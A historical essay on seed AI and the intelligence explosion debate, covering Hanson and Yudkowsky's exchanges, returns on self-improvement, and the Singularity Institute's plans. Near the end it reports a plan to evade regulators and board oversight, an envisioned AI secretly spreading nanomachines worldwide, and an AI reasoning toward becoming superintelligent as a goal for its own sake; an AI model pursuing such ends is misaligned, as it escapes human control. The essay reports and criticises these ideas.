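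Hanson then offered a simpler model, in which the AI has a list of ideas for improving itself. Each idea will either fail or make the AI 10 per cent better, and the AI has some indication of which are the most promising. Every success lets it carry out the next idea faster. But because it tries the best ideas first, it has to test more and more of them before it finds one that works, and each takes more work to implement.

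An AI could keep improving itself with or without an intelligence explosion, depending on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each improvement raises the AI's ability by 10 per cent and the first takes a month. An explosion occurs only in the first of three cases, where later improvements need no more work than the first and the whole series takes no more than 11 months, however many there are. If each needs 10 per cent more work than the one before, the AI makes one improvement a month indefinitely and doubles its ability about every seven months. If each needs 20 per cent more, the fiftieth alone takes about six years.

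Yudkowsky wrote, "Now *that's* the kind of argument I wanted to hear!" Hanson replied that he had made the same argument in his first comment on Vinge.

Yudkowsky agreed that an AI at any one level of intelligence would find improvement easy at first and then hard, as AM and EURISKO had. But he thought that a real jump in intelligence would give it a new list of possible improvements. He imagined a world in which all physicists had the same brainpower. They would not discover Newton's theory of gravity until they were all as intelligent as Newton, and they would then stay at that level until they all became as intelligent as Einstein. Human research is fairly steady because it combines occasional geniuses with many ordinary researchers. A single AI would have no such mixture, so its progress would come in spurts.

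He compared the AI to a climber on a ladder where each rung lengthens the climber's arms. If the climber can't reach the next rung after a few tries, it hangs there until a human gives it a boost. The analogy is helpful, but it leaves out the spacing of the rungs. The climber will reach the top only if its arms grow faster than the gaps between rungs, and Hanson's objection was that the gaps grow too.

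Hanson said the same about changes to the architecture, since programmers would also try their best ideas first. Yudkowsky answered that he meant the levels the AI pushes itself through, not the ones its programmers try. Hanson felt that they were going in circles, but he granted that the AI could add new ideas to its list as it progressed. He replied that many other growing systems could do so too, and that this had rarely made them grow faster than exponentially. "[D]o we have any *arguments* suggesting this should be different?" he asked.

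Damien Sullivan had described one such system, the company, earlier in the month. He wrote that companies are already superhuman, since no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747, and that they modify themselves by merging, splitting and recombining. Yet they have done this for a long time without getting far ahead of everyone else.

Hanson had the stronger argument in this exchange. Yudkowsky gave a good reason to expect uneven progress, but no reason to think that each new list of possible improvements would include enough easy ones to reach the next level. Hanson's examples could not show that the lists would run out, either, because the people in them all had the same kind of brain.

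In his invited comment, Mitchell Porter suggested making assumptions about how hard it is to increase intelligence with given resources, then working out what follows. He added the programmer's warning, "Garbage In, Garbage Out". On 20 September he told the list that he had settled the open questions by flipping a coin, and that there was indeed a "big win" waiting for the first human-level AIs.

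### One firm or many?

Ten years later, Hanson and Yudkowsky held a longer debate in a series of blog posts. By then Hanson was at George Mason University and Yudkowsky was working on AI full time. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts, with contributions from James Miller and Carl Shulman. "Foom" was their slang for an AI improving its own capabilities very quickly.

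Hanson began on 12 November 2008 with a story about UberTool, a company whose tools are unusually good at improving one another. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements to itself, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that tools often help improve each other, but that the resulting bursts of improvement usually end quickly, and that no more than three in history had been large and long enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

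Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Hanson thought that if any group could have outpaced the rest of the world by improving its own tools, it was this one, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Engelbart had the key ideas, but most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

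This repeated the argument about large and small insights, but Engelbart was a much better example than Cyc because he had actually been trying to start a loop of self-improvement.

Yudkowsky attributed Engelbart's failure to a lack of "recursivity", meaning the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next improvement or changes its structure. A mouse makes an engineer's work easier but doesn't change the engineer's brain. Hanson wrote that he wasn't sure he understood the term.

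Hanson also listed the factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap is larger if past wins help a firm win again, or if the design is "lumpy", so that quality depends on a few crucial choices. It is smaller if rivals can copy the leader's work, share its technical standards or supply it with parts. He thought farming and industry had produced less extreme winners than the origin of life because information by then leaked much more easily.

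Yudkowsky accepted all of these factors and added more. He thought AI projects with different values would be less willing to share their work than Engelbart had been with other scientists. An AI that took over all the poorly defended computers on the Internet might also be able to keep rival AIs off them.

These posts distinguished how fast AI would improve from whether the improvement would stay within one project, two questions the 1998 debate had often combined. The world economy could double every month while thousands of firms traded improvements and none was able to take over. Or one project could get so far ahead that the rest no longer mattered. The size of insights affects both questions. A project might keep one enormous insight to itself, but it would be hard to gather thousands of small ones without buying, borrowing or copying from others.

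The question Hanson asked in September 1998 was still open at the end of their debate. He titled one of his closing posts "What Core Argument?", and the next post in the book, by Yudkowsky, is "What I Think, If Not Why".

### Counting the returns

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) called the missing quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can use its intelligence to get faster computers or better algorithms, which make it more intelligent. The paper examines whether each round of improvement enables another at least as large.

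Yudkowsky explained the idea using the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in a Chicago rackets court in December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. Physicists use k for the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in this way (this is not the k in the growth law above). The reaction grows exponentially at any constant k above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down.

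The output grew this slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were released late, as the fission fragments decayed. Without those neutrons, k would have been below 1 and the reaction would have died out. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

An AI can rewrite its software or take over more computers almost at once, but it has to wait for a new chip factory. The rapid rise Yudkowsky described therefore requires the quick gains to keep producing further gains, at least until the AI finds a faster way to make hardware.

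He described three possible outcomes. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is less than 1, because most problems take exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. An AI that puts w units of work into improving itself gains only log(w). With base-10 logarithms, 1,000 units of work produce a gain of 3. If the AI reinvests those 3 units, the gain rises to 3.0013, and after that it barely changes. In this scenario, a million copies of von Neumann would together do only slightly more than one.

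In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, k is slightly greater than 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Any single AI is a tiny part of that economy and gets most of its improvements from the rest. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson, though he noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. Hanson still expected much faster growth, with the economy eventually doubling in between a month and a year.

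The third outcome is the "intelligence explosion", where prompt gains alone push k well above 1. In support of it, Yudkowsky argued that human evolution had not needed exponentially more time for each large gain in ability. He also argued that humans had never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computers to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons, but that an AI could make such improvements to itself. He called his summary of the evolutionary evidence "incredibly oversimplified" and gave a longer version later in the paper.

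The paper reverses one of Yudkowsky's positions from 1998, when he refused to draw a curve from past trends. He now wanted each side to write down its curve and state which possibilities it thought the historical record ruled out, with evidence from hominid brains, chips and chess programs. Porter had suggested something close to this, with history as a check on the garbage. Yudkowsky still distrusted arguments from supposedly similar events and wanted models of what had caused those events.

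Yudkowsky had no value for k, however. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate that his pile would start between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody understood the difficulty of improving a general AI that well, and he presented the whole subject as an open problem. The slope de/di from *Singularity Analysis* was still unknown fifteen years later.

Hanson later proposed to spend three years analysing a "multipolar" future, in which no single AI dominates. He chose to study AIs that come from a fairly steady accumulation of software tools, rather than those that come from a dramatic breakthrough in the architecture of minds.

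## Why did its proponents think a seed AI so hard to build?

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky called the creation of any mind "the hardest solvable intellectual task in existence". He was writing about Chrystalyn, a simplified AI that he meant to build years before Elisson and that would have lacked the machinery to alter its own design. He evidently thought that the hard part was getting any mind to work at all, however dull, and that a seed AI would not avoid this difficulty by starting below human level.

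Yudkowsky gave five main reasons, some much stronger than others, in the *Plan* and in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a chapter he wrote in 2002.

### No short principle of intelligence

Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to need a "tremendous amount of original, brilliant coding and architectural design". He rejected the view, which he attributed to earlier AI researchers, that a few simple principles could produce AI if combined with either a lot of hardware or a lot of knowledge. He suspected that these researchers believed this because they had only small teams and computers weaker than a pocket calculator from 2000, and so adopted theories of the mind under which those resources would be enough.

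By 2002 Yudkowsky was calling the habit of explaining intelligence by one simple principle "physics envy". Physicists win Nobel Prizes for finding a simple layer underneath complicated phenomena, but AI researchers already know that the bottom layer of their machine is ones and zeros. They are like someone who knows that bicycles are made of atoms and still has to decide which atoms to use and where to put them. A theory that minds are essentially logical, parallel or random leaves nearly all of those decisions open.

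He added that the brain doesn't look like the product of one principle. The cerebral cortex, its folded outer layer, has 52 anatomically distinct areas on each side. He also thought AI researchers kept returning to search trees, neural networks and genetic algorithms because each works alone, so a programmer can use one without first building a memory or a sense of sight. He thought EURISKO's self-editing heuristics were probably just as general, but nobody could put them together in an afternoon, and hardly anyone used them again.

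The anatomical evidence is weaker than it looks, because many areas of the brain could be running the same procedure on different inputs. In one of Yudkowsky's own examples, people seem to have a brain region for recognising faces, which an AI designer might leave out as a human peculiarity. But the psychologist Susan Carey had found signs that people use the same machinery to acquire any very fine visual expertise. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who simplifies the human design may throw away something important. His example also suggests that one mechanism can do what looked like several jobs, as believers in simple principles hoped.

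He also mentioned that 750 megabytes of DNA are enough to specify a human being. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, or about 17,000 for every bit of that DNA. The genes therefore can't specify each connection separately, and most of the detail must come from rules for growth and learning. These rules may still be long and complicated, so the figure doesn't prove Yudkowsky wrong, but it does limit how much anyone would have to design. Yudkowsky's opponents have since gained much better evidence from large trained networks.

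### Parts that need each other

Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depended on many parts that each did a job for the others, as the heart does in the body. The heart doesn't directly help anyone catch prey, but it serves the other organs, and losing it kills a person rather than making them slightly less efficient.

He illustrated this by asking readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a glass pyramid with rounded edges, and he tried to reconstruct how he had arrived at it. His mind must first have picked out the shape of a triangle, ignoring the colour and thickness of its lines. A triangle is flat and a light bulb is solid, so the triangle became a pyramid. The sharp edges of a glass pyramid could cut someone, so they became round. All this took less than a second. He did not offer it as evidence, since people can't observe most of what happens in their minds. A program with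 the concepts "triangle" and "light bulb" but no ability to form images would never have discovered the problem with the edges.

Yudkowsky listed three requirements for a concept. The AI must be able to use it to recognise examples in sensory input and to imagine them. The concept must have enough internal structure to combine with other concepts. The AI must also be able to learn it from experience with a practical amount of computing. He thought the difficulties of meeting these requirements multiply instead of adding up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one design in ten meets each requirement. Programmers would have to try about 30 designs if they could deal with the requirements separately, but only one design in a thousand would meet all three.

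This also makes it harder to learn from testing. Programmers usually build part of a program, run it, and learn from what goes wrong. But if a program can't picture a triangular light bulb, its makers won't know whether its concepts are poor or are good but need better imagery to work with. The project may have little to show for its first few years even if everything is going well.

Yudkowsky made an exception for the senses, which evolved early and rely less on the rest of the mind. He thought this was why researchers working on machine vision and robot movement continued to make real progress. To get around the difficulty, he proposed building crude versions of all the necessary parts together. They might form a "complete but imbecilic mind", which its makers could then improve piece by piece, with each improvement showing in the behaviour of the whole. He called getting to that stage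 "a heroic feat in itself".

The comparison with the heart is too strong. Brain damage can leave people unable to recognise faces or form new memories but still able to reason well. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, the entrepreneur Peter Voss (2002) cites Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking as evidence that a mind can do without most of its senses or nearly all movement. He uses this to justify giving his own AI very limited senses. But evolution had already adapted Keller's brain to sight and hearing, and Hawking was an adult when he fell ill. Such cases show that a mind can survive the loss of some abilities, but not that anyone can assemble a mind one ability at a time and see it work at every stage.

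### An AI that knows what its parts are for

Yudkowsky considered an AI that was not a seed "considerably easier" to write, largely because it would not have to understand what each of its parts was for. In 2002, Yudkowsky described four levels of this understanding:

- The AI can rewrite code without changing the method, as an optimising compiler does.
- It knows what a piece of code is for, so it can replace one method with another that does the same job.
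- It can connect a simple measure of usefulness, such as how quickly it recalls a concept, with the algorithm responsible, and so try out new algorithms.
- It has an idea of what intelligence is, can trace this through its own thinking down to the source code, and can add something new that contributes to the whole.

His example of replacing a method was a stack, a store from which a program always takes the most recently added item. A programmer can build one as a chain of linked records or as a row of numbered slots, and the code for each looks quite different. He wrote that an AI that could work out for itself what the two had in common was already beyond the state of the art.

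The requirement also limits how the makers can work, because they can't explain a part that they don't understand. Engineers often try things until something works and find out why later, if ever. Voss recommended "a willingness to experiment and implement poorly understood algorithms" to cope with complexity. The builders of a seed AI could do this only if they later worked out why each part was useful.

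But the AI might not need to understand its own design before it became intelligent. Yudkowsky expected a young AI to understand only small parts of itself, and to improve them according to simple measures that the programmers supplied. Voss went further and left that understanding to a second phase, after the AI had learned a great deal about other things. It could then study its own design documents, much as a person studies neuroscience. If this is feasible, the need for self-understanding makes a seed AI harder to finish but not much harder to start.

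### Why access to its own code is not enough

In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky imagined giving self-improving programs an enormous amount of computing power. Word processors and other programs all over the world would share whatever they learned in a "Planetary AI Pool". One program might discover that people who make regular entries in a document like each entry dated, and the others could then download the trick. They could also exchange lower-level heuristics, such as investigating cases close to an extreme.

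He doubted that this would lead to the Singularity. The pool would apply far more computing power to adjusting bits of code, but no more intelligence than a single machine could. He worried that the programs would find all the easy improvements in the first two days, "after which nothing interesting will happen". A later version of the AI would understand and rewrite much of its own code, but he called this "necessary, but not sufficient", because the AI would also need some creativity before the loop could start.

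Yudkowsky argued in 2002 that a program that searches for improvements can find more of them with more computing power, but each further step requires exponentially more, and it will never find some kinds at all. He thought self-improvement starts to matter when the AI understands enough for one improvement to reveal others. He therefore warned that self-improvement was "not a cheap way to achieve AI".

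Yudkowsky made an exception for very fast hardware. If nanotechnology arrived before AI, he wanted to have a "brute-force" seed AI ready, which would make up for its stupidity by searching more widely. He believed that Deep Blue had examined two billion moves a second and Kasparov two, and concluded that Deep Blue was about a billionth as smart. (The usual figure for Deep Blue is 200 million, which would make it a hundred-millionth as smart.) On computers built atom by atom, a similarly stupid seed AI might improve itself to human level, if it could tell what needed improving.

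He regarded creativity and computing power as partly interchangeable. But Deep Blue also had the rules of chess, which define a win. A program searching for a better mind would need some way to recognise one, which more computing power would not provide.

### Waiting for insights

Yudkowsky thought that hard work alone rarely produces a fundamental breakthrough, which takes "either genius or a lucky experiment". He quoted John McCarthy, a founder of AI, who once said that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects". Yudkowsky didn't know how much of this was still needed. He aspired to be "the Drexler of transhuman AI", and hoped that one Drexler and another 0.3 Manhattan projects would be enough.

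Nobody can schedule the arrival of a genius or a lucky experiment, and Yudkowsky called it "utterly impossible" to estimate how long true research would take. He still published a staged plan. He set a target of 2010 because he thought AI had to arrive by then to come before nanotechnological weapons, not because he had estimated the work involved. He guessed that without a special effort, AI would take until about 2020.

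This is a reason to be uncertain more than a reason to think the task hard, since an insight that nobody can schedule might come next week. Yudkowsky also doubted that insight was what the project lacked. After reading Lenat's papers on EURISKO, he decided that the main talent needed to design a mind was "the ability to grit your teeth" and write all the features the program needs, even if this is "a bloody lot of work". A manager can schedule that kind of work, at least roughly. He wrote that the plan did not rely on finding more geniuses, because he already had enough ideas, and added that he would surely laugh at this in five years.

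The project needed many programmers and a lot of money if the main obstacle was the amount of work, but if the obstacle was a lack of ideas, hiring more people would do little good until somebody had them. The *Plan* tries to provide for both possibilities, with volunteers to share the programming and a small number of brilliant people to design the architecture.

### Could anyone build one step by step?

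Yudkowsky thought people could engineer a seed AI in steps, and he considered deliberate engineering their great advantage over evolution.

Yudkowsky used the genetic code as an example of a design that evolution can hardly change. Living things read DNA in groups of three letters. The 64 possible groups stand for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many are redundant. Evolution could in principle give a spare group a new meaning and make new kinds of protein possible, but the change would disrupt existing proteins throughout the organism unless millions of other changes happened at the same moment. A programmer can routinely change the meaning of a command and update every line that uses it before running the program again. The designers of an AI can likewise plan several new components together, even if each would be useless or harmful alone.

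In September 1998, Yudkowsky told Hanson that he fully expected "a long period while we add more computers and fiddle continuously with the code", but he doubted that such work would be enough. He thought that faster code and better heuristics would not produce a new architecture, and that programmers could not create general intelligence by writing a chess player, a translator, a medical adviser, and so on through every human skill. In his view, people apply the same general ability to all these subjects, and a collection of separate programs would lack it.

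His opinion of intermediate products also changed. In the *Plan*, he planned for commercial AI tools to develop gradually into the raw material for Elisson. Three years later he wrote that "tool-level AI" was "highly overrated" as a step towards anything more complex. Such AI either does what programmers directly specify or learns in one domain by a method they chose. He now wanted to start with a primitive general intelligence and make it more sophisticated.

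He therefore thought that people could build a seed AI in stages, but that its abilities might not grow in proportion to the work. These claims are consistent, and something similar is true of many machines. An aeroplane with only one wing, for example, can't fly at all. But this makes the proposal hard to check, because for a long time neither the builders nor anyone paying them could easily tell whether a project was close to a working mind or making no progress.

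### Routes that need less design

Other people hoped to reach human-level AI without designing so much of it. Some wanted to evolve a mind in a computer or copy one from a brain. Moravec relied more on faster hardware, while Goertzel and Voss relied more on learning from experience.

| Route | What people would have to understand | What would do much of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Seed AI | How the parts of a mind work together, and why | The AI's redesign of itself |
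| Evolution in a computer | How to choose which programs reproduce | Many generations of trial and error |
| Copying a brain | How brain cells work | The structure of the original brain |
| Moravec's robots | How to make each generation somewhat more capable | Faster hardware |
| Learning from experience | How to learn, and how to use what is learned | Experience and teaching |

To evolve a seed AI in a computer, programmers would start with a population of simple programs, make random changes, keep the most successful programs and repeat. Yudkowsky described evolution as a cycle of designing and testing in which the designer has zero intelligence. It is especially bad at producing parts that are useful only together. If five genes for different parts of the eye each occurred independently in a fifth of the population, only one individual in 3,125 would have all five. In practice, evolution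 can add a part only if it is useful as soon as it appears.

Voss also rejected this approach. He pointed out that nobody knows how to measure general intelligence on a single scale, so the programmers would have no score for choosing the winners. They could let the programs compete instead, but this would amount to replaying natural evolution. The results would also be hard for people to understand, which is a serious defect in a seed AI.

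The best reply is that evolution didn't select directly for intelligence either, only for survival and reproduction, and it is still the only process known to have produced a general intelligence. Yudkowsky accepted this, writing that general cognition might not be needed to start self-improvement, since "[e]volution managed without it". He found the possibility rather disturbing, because he couldn't think of a way to give such a system a human moral outlook. The practical objection is that natural selection took whole populations and hundreds of millions of years.

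People could copy a brain by scanning it in enough detail to record its cells and connections, then simulating them on a computer. Transhumanists called this uploading. Hanson had argued in *Extropy* in 1994 that it would require an understanding of brain cells but not of how they produce a mind. If he was right, Yudkowsky's arguments about design would be largely irrelevant, because evolution has already put the parts together in a way that works. People could also easily measure progress by how finely they could scan brains and how fast they could simulate them.

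Voss answered with the familiar comparison to flight. People found it much easier to build planes than to copy birds, and a brain includes machinery for growth and self-repair that a computer doesn't need. The comparison doesn't fully answer Hanson's point, since the inventors of the aeroplane had a fair idea of how wings produce lift, while nobody had a comparable theory of intelligence. Yudkowsky objected to uploading mainly because of the time it would take, and guessed in the *Plan* that at the current pace it would arrive around 2040, twenty years later than AI.

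A copied brain would also be a poor seed at first, because people don't understand their own design. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky imagined suddenly gaining the ability to reprogram his neurons. He didn't know whether he could raise himself to superintelligence, and thought he would accidentally cripple himself before he got very far. But a copied brain could run at high speed, keep a backup and experiment on spare copies, which would make such accidents easier to undo.

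**Faster hardware.** In a 1998 paper, Moravec estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match the brain. He started from the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, because it detects edges and movement, as robot vision programs do. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he arrived at 100 trillion instructions a second for the brain, and expected cheap computers to reach this speed in the 2020s. He expected robots to develop through stages comparable to lizards, mice, monkeys and people. Better hardware would make each stage possible, but the software would still have to be developed.

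Yudkowsky made fun of people who blamed AI's failures on slow computers. He imagined researchers who didn't know how addition works and tried to build an "Artificial Addition" machine by storing every sum as a separate fact. To add any two 32-bit numbers, the machine would need about 18 billion billion entries. Futurists would blame the project's failure on a lack of computing power, though the researchers only needed the rule for carrying digits.

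He admitted that the analogy was partly unfair. It also works against his own first argument, because once someone understands addition, a short rule replaces the enormous table. If intelligence were like that, the believers in simple principles would be right that such principles exist, and would just not have found them yet.

Moravec's approach at least let people make forecasts. Yudkowsky's chapter suggests a different way to estimate the brain's power, by counting each signal at a synapse, a connection between nerve cells, as one operation. A hundred trillion synapses at up to 200 signals a second would give 20,000 trillion operations a second, which is 200 times Moravec's figure. But if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, as Yudkowsky assumed, the higher estimate delays the forecast by only about eleven years. No one could predict to within eleven years when the missing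 ideas would arrive. Faster computers would also make it cheaper to test ideas, but this helps only if somebody has a promising one.

**Learning from experience.** Voss and Goertzel, who had led the AI company Webmind until it closed in 2001, wanted their systems to learn most of what they knew by interacting with an environment and with teachers. Human brains learn this way with fixed low-level machinery, as Goertzel had reminded Yudkowsky in their exchange about self-modification. Someone taking this route could therefore wait until much later to have the system rewrite its source code.

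Voss proposed that general intelligence consists of a limited number of closely connected abilities. The system must remember and recognise patterns, relate them to each other, learn actions, respond to feedback from its goals, and adjust its own settings. His prototype stored everything it learned in one network, which he compared to Goertzel's 1993 "dual network", a combination of a hierarchy and a web of associations. The prototype ran on an ordinary PC with a two-gigahertz processor, and Voss believed that existing hardware was adequate if the design was right.

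Voss called this a form of seed AI, since the programmers would supply a few well-chosen abilities and the system would extend them by learning. He and Yudkowsky both thought that people should design a mind deliberately, that it had to work as a whole, and that no single invention would be enough. They disagreed about how much people had to design. Voss claimed that language, logic and abstract thought would need no further basic abilities, because the genetic differences between higher animals and humans are small and evolution took little time to produce them. He acknowledged that this claim was controversial.

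Yudkowsky agreed that deliberate thought was a late addition, "the last layer of icing on the cake". But a short last step doesn't show that the earlier steps were easy, and an AI project would have to take those too. He also distinguished a method that programmers can apply to any problem from a mind that can deal with any problem. A neural network can learn many things if its data provide a gradual enough path to the answer, but he thought it would still lack the organisation that lets a person work out what to do without such a path.

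Voss's best reply was that he could build something soon and test it. In one proposed test, the system would watch the video monitors and alarm panels of a factory or office building. It would learn what was normal just by watching and report it as green. A trainer would show it examples of minor disturbances, which it would report as yellow, and it would report anything else as red. This test would give the builders the early feedback that Yudkowsky's design lacked. But Voss admitted that nobody had agreed on a test for low-level general intelligence, and a much simpler program could pass this one by raising the alarm at anything that didn't match its stored examples.

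## How did they plan to build one, and what came of it?

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky proposed developing a new programming language, a series of simpler AIs and an industry that would use them before building the seed AI. He hoped to finish by 2010, before anyone could start a war with nanotechnology. In July 2000 he and his supporters founded the Singularity Institute to do the work, but it soon replaced the *Plan* with a smaller one. The institute never built a seed AI, and over the next few years it turned from trying to create superhuman intelligence to studying how to make it safe.

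### Working backwards from Elisson

In June 1999, Yudkowsky told O'Regan that Elisson would have to wait for better hardware and for volunteers who could write a new kind of software. He had already found what looked like a way to get them. According to the *Plan*, he had realised on 28 April that a programming language he was designing could lead to a self-optimizing compiler, and the compiler to a seed AI. He started from Elisson and worked backwards to fill in the stages.

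| Stage | What programmers would build | What it would contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Flare Zero | A cut-down first version of the language | Volunteers, experience and credibility |
| Aicore One, or Chrystalyn | A simplified AI to which anyone could add domdules | AI that businesses would pay to use |
| Flare One and Two | The full language, then a version with AI built in | Easier programming, including of AIs |
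| Aicore Two | An AI rewritten in Flare, with copies that shared what they learned | A bigger market and more contributors |
| Self-optimizing compiler | An AI that could read and rewrite any program | An AI's access to all its own code |
| Aicore Three | An AI that could link up its own domdules | Parts close to those of a real mind |
| Elisson | The seed AI | Transhuman intelligence |

Flare would use XML, a text format that labels every item and lets people add new labels, to store programs, their data and a record of what each program was doing. Yudkowsky called the language "annotative" because a programmer could attach a note to anything without disturbing the rest. In a payroll program, for example, someone could mark certain salaries as provisional, and older parts of the program that didn't recognise the mark would ignore it. An AI could also add notes. If one of its codelets detected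 a wasteful loop, it could record this in the program itself.

Yudkowsky had about 500 kilobytes of notes on Flare but no finished design, and he accused himself of "aggravated vaporware" (vaporware is software announced before it exists). He could have written the first AI in Python, an existing language, but he still wanted to start with Flare because it was easier to explain and hand over to another programmer, and it would be useful to people sooner. He worried that without an early success the institute would be "just another AI project with one or two researchers".

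Aicore would provide the general reasoning, and companies would add domdules for their own business. Yudkowsky wanted to promise them cheaper software rather than a replacement for human experts, because earlier AI companies had tried to replace experts and failed. By his figures, information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so an AI that helped people write and debug programs could pay for its own development. The core would be open-source, so anyone could read, use and improve the code free of charge. He compared this to the Web, where small teams had written the basic protocols and the rest of the world had supplied the pages.

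The industry was also supposed to keep computers getting faster. Yudkowsky thought ordinary software no longer gave people much reason to buy the latest machine, so chip makers might not be able to afford their next factories. He wanted word processors and accounting programs to become "scalable", as Deep Blue and EURISKO were, so that a more powerful computer would make them better and not just faster. Customers would then pay for the hardware Elisson needed.

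He planned it this way because he believed the last stage was research that nobody could schedule. He called Elisson the deepest research project humanity would ever face, and wrote that every earlier stage existed to create the largest possible base of support for it. By the time the project began in earnest, there would be a suitable language, companies that profited from each small advance, and thousands of programmers with years of practice in writing domdules. If Elisson failed, somebody else could use the same base to try another design.

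The plan was sensible in that its early stages would have been useful even without the later ones. But it depended on a chain of commercial successes. If businesses had found Chrystalyn too slow, or had preferred ordinary debugging tools, no industry would have existed to support the later stages.

Yudkowsky hoped to release Flare Zero within a year and to have Chrystalyn doing something impressive within two or three. After four years Chrystalyn might have a substantial number of users, leaving six years for everything else. He called these times "wild guesses" and admitted that they made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". The stages after Flare Zero and Aicore One included all the hardest ones, and he made no schedule for them.

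He guessed that he could begin with about $100,000, and that $300,000 would pay two programmers for three years. The full programme, with research teams and large publicity campaigns, might cost between $100 million and $1 billion. If the final AI needed more computing power than the institute had, he would rent a supercomputer for a few days, perhaps for a couple of million dollars.

### The race against nanotechnology

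The 2010 target came from Yudkowsky's forecasts for other technologies. He estimated when each would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and none of the others came first. In 1995 Drexler had predicted nanotechnology for 2015, but after a series of reported breakthroughs and large investments, Yudkowsky gave it an even chance of arriving by 2010. He forecast AI for 2020, so somebody had to speed it up by ten years to meet the target. He thought this was possible because AI was easy to invest in.

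He expected powerful organizations to develop nanotechnological weapons as quickly as they could and then use them for blackmail or attack. He thought most of the world's population would probably be casualties, with a significant chance that nobody would survive. He suggested designing space stations in advance so that a few people could live through the war. He also wanted to store the basic knowledge of AI in Australia, in case a nuclear war set civilization back by decades.

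If Elisson came first, it would design nanotechnology for the institute, which would have a small basement laboratory with a powerful microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. Yudkowsky thought this might take a couple of days. Tiny machines would then spread secretly around the world until there were enough to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots.

The forecast was wrong. More than fifteen years after the deadline, nobody has built self-copying machines of the sort he feared. That deadline was his main reason for haste. He wrote that humanity could not "afford to be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get". Without the threat of nanotechnology, it would have been much harder to justify switching on an AI whose goals nobody could predict.

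Yudkowsky was also determined that nobody should stop the project at the last moment. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the AI is almost ready when the institute's directors lose their nerve or start demanding changes to its goals. He therefore wanted staff contracts that let the engineers leave with the code. If the government regulated AI, the project might move to Australia or China, or accept code from anonymous programmers. He had already given up the idea of running the final AI across the Internet because it would attract regulation and protest.

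He answered the question of who should decide how to program the last AI with "Well, me, of course." More seriously, he said the decision belonged to whoever understood the AI best. He considered this an engineering question and thought a vote would only make the answer worse. But votes, boards and governments can also stop engineers who are wrong, and he proposed no substitute for them.

### The Singularity Institute and its smaller plan

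The institute began with money from two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, and employed Yudkowsky as a research fellow. In a note added to the *Plan*, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute no longer intended to develop its AI as open source and might not need to create an industry. Instead, a private research team would build the seed AI in three stages. He kept the old plan as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than he now expected.

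This was a large change from the original text, in which he had argued that any project working alone would use up its resources on a few simple algorithms and basic tools. He changed his mind mostly because of the new version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which he thought might allow a smaller group to succeed. He had a new theory, but he had not yet built or tested anything that showed it would save work.

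Volunteers began work on Flare in 2001, but the institute dropped the language before it was finished. Nobody wrote Chrystalyn or any later Aicore, so the industry planned around them never had a product. Elisson remained a design. In these years the institute mainly produced documents, and more and more of them were about the goals a seed AI would have.

### An AI that would find its own goals

Robots in Isaac Asimov's science fiction have built-in laws, the first of which forbids them to harm humans. The 1998 version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* had a section headed "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws". Its rule, which Yudkowsky discussed on the list that September, was "Never allow arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals to enter the AI." The novelist Damien Broderick asked how any limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would consider arbitrary or illogical. Yudkowsky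 answered that this was no reason to add every coercion people wanted, and that doing so would be suicidal.

Yudkowsky argued against built-in laws partly on engineering grounds. Such a law needs special code to enforce it and more code to protect it, and an AI that can rewrite itself may eventually remove both. He also thought he had no right to choose the AI's goals, because he didn't know what was right. In August 1999, he wrote that he served "an unspecified that-which-is-right" and would create a superintelligence so that someone could find out what it was.

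Until it found out, the AI would use interim goals. Yudkowsky explained how these would arise in a February 1999 reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI starts with no goals and reasons that either at least one goal has some value or none does. If no goal has value, nothing the AI does matters, so it can act as if something matters without having to believe it.

Suppose, with an invented number, that the AI sees only a 1 per cent chance that anything matters. Let V(A) and V(B) be the values of two actions if something does. The expected advantage of A over B is

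0.01 × [V(A) − V(B)] + 0.99 × 0

Because the second term is always zero, the 1 per cent makes the advantage smaller but can't change which action is better. So even an AI that strongly doubts anything matters should choose as if something does.

The AI still has to compare the two actions without knowing what the valuable goal is. Yudkowsky's solution was to look for actions that help with almost any goal. Thinking about a goal usually makes it easier to achieve, so the AI should think about the unknown goal. A superintelligence would be better at identifying and achieving the goal, so the AI should also try to become one.

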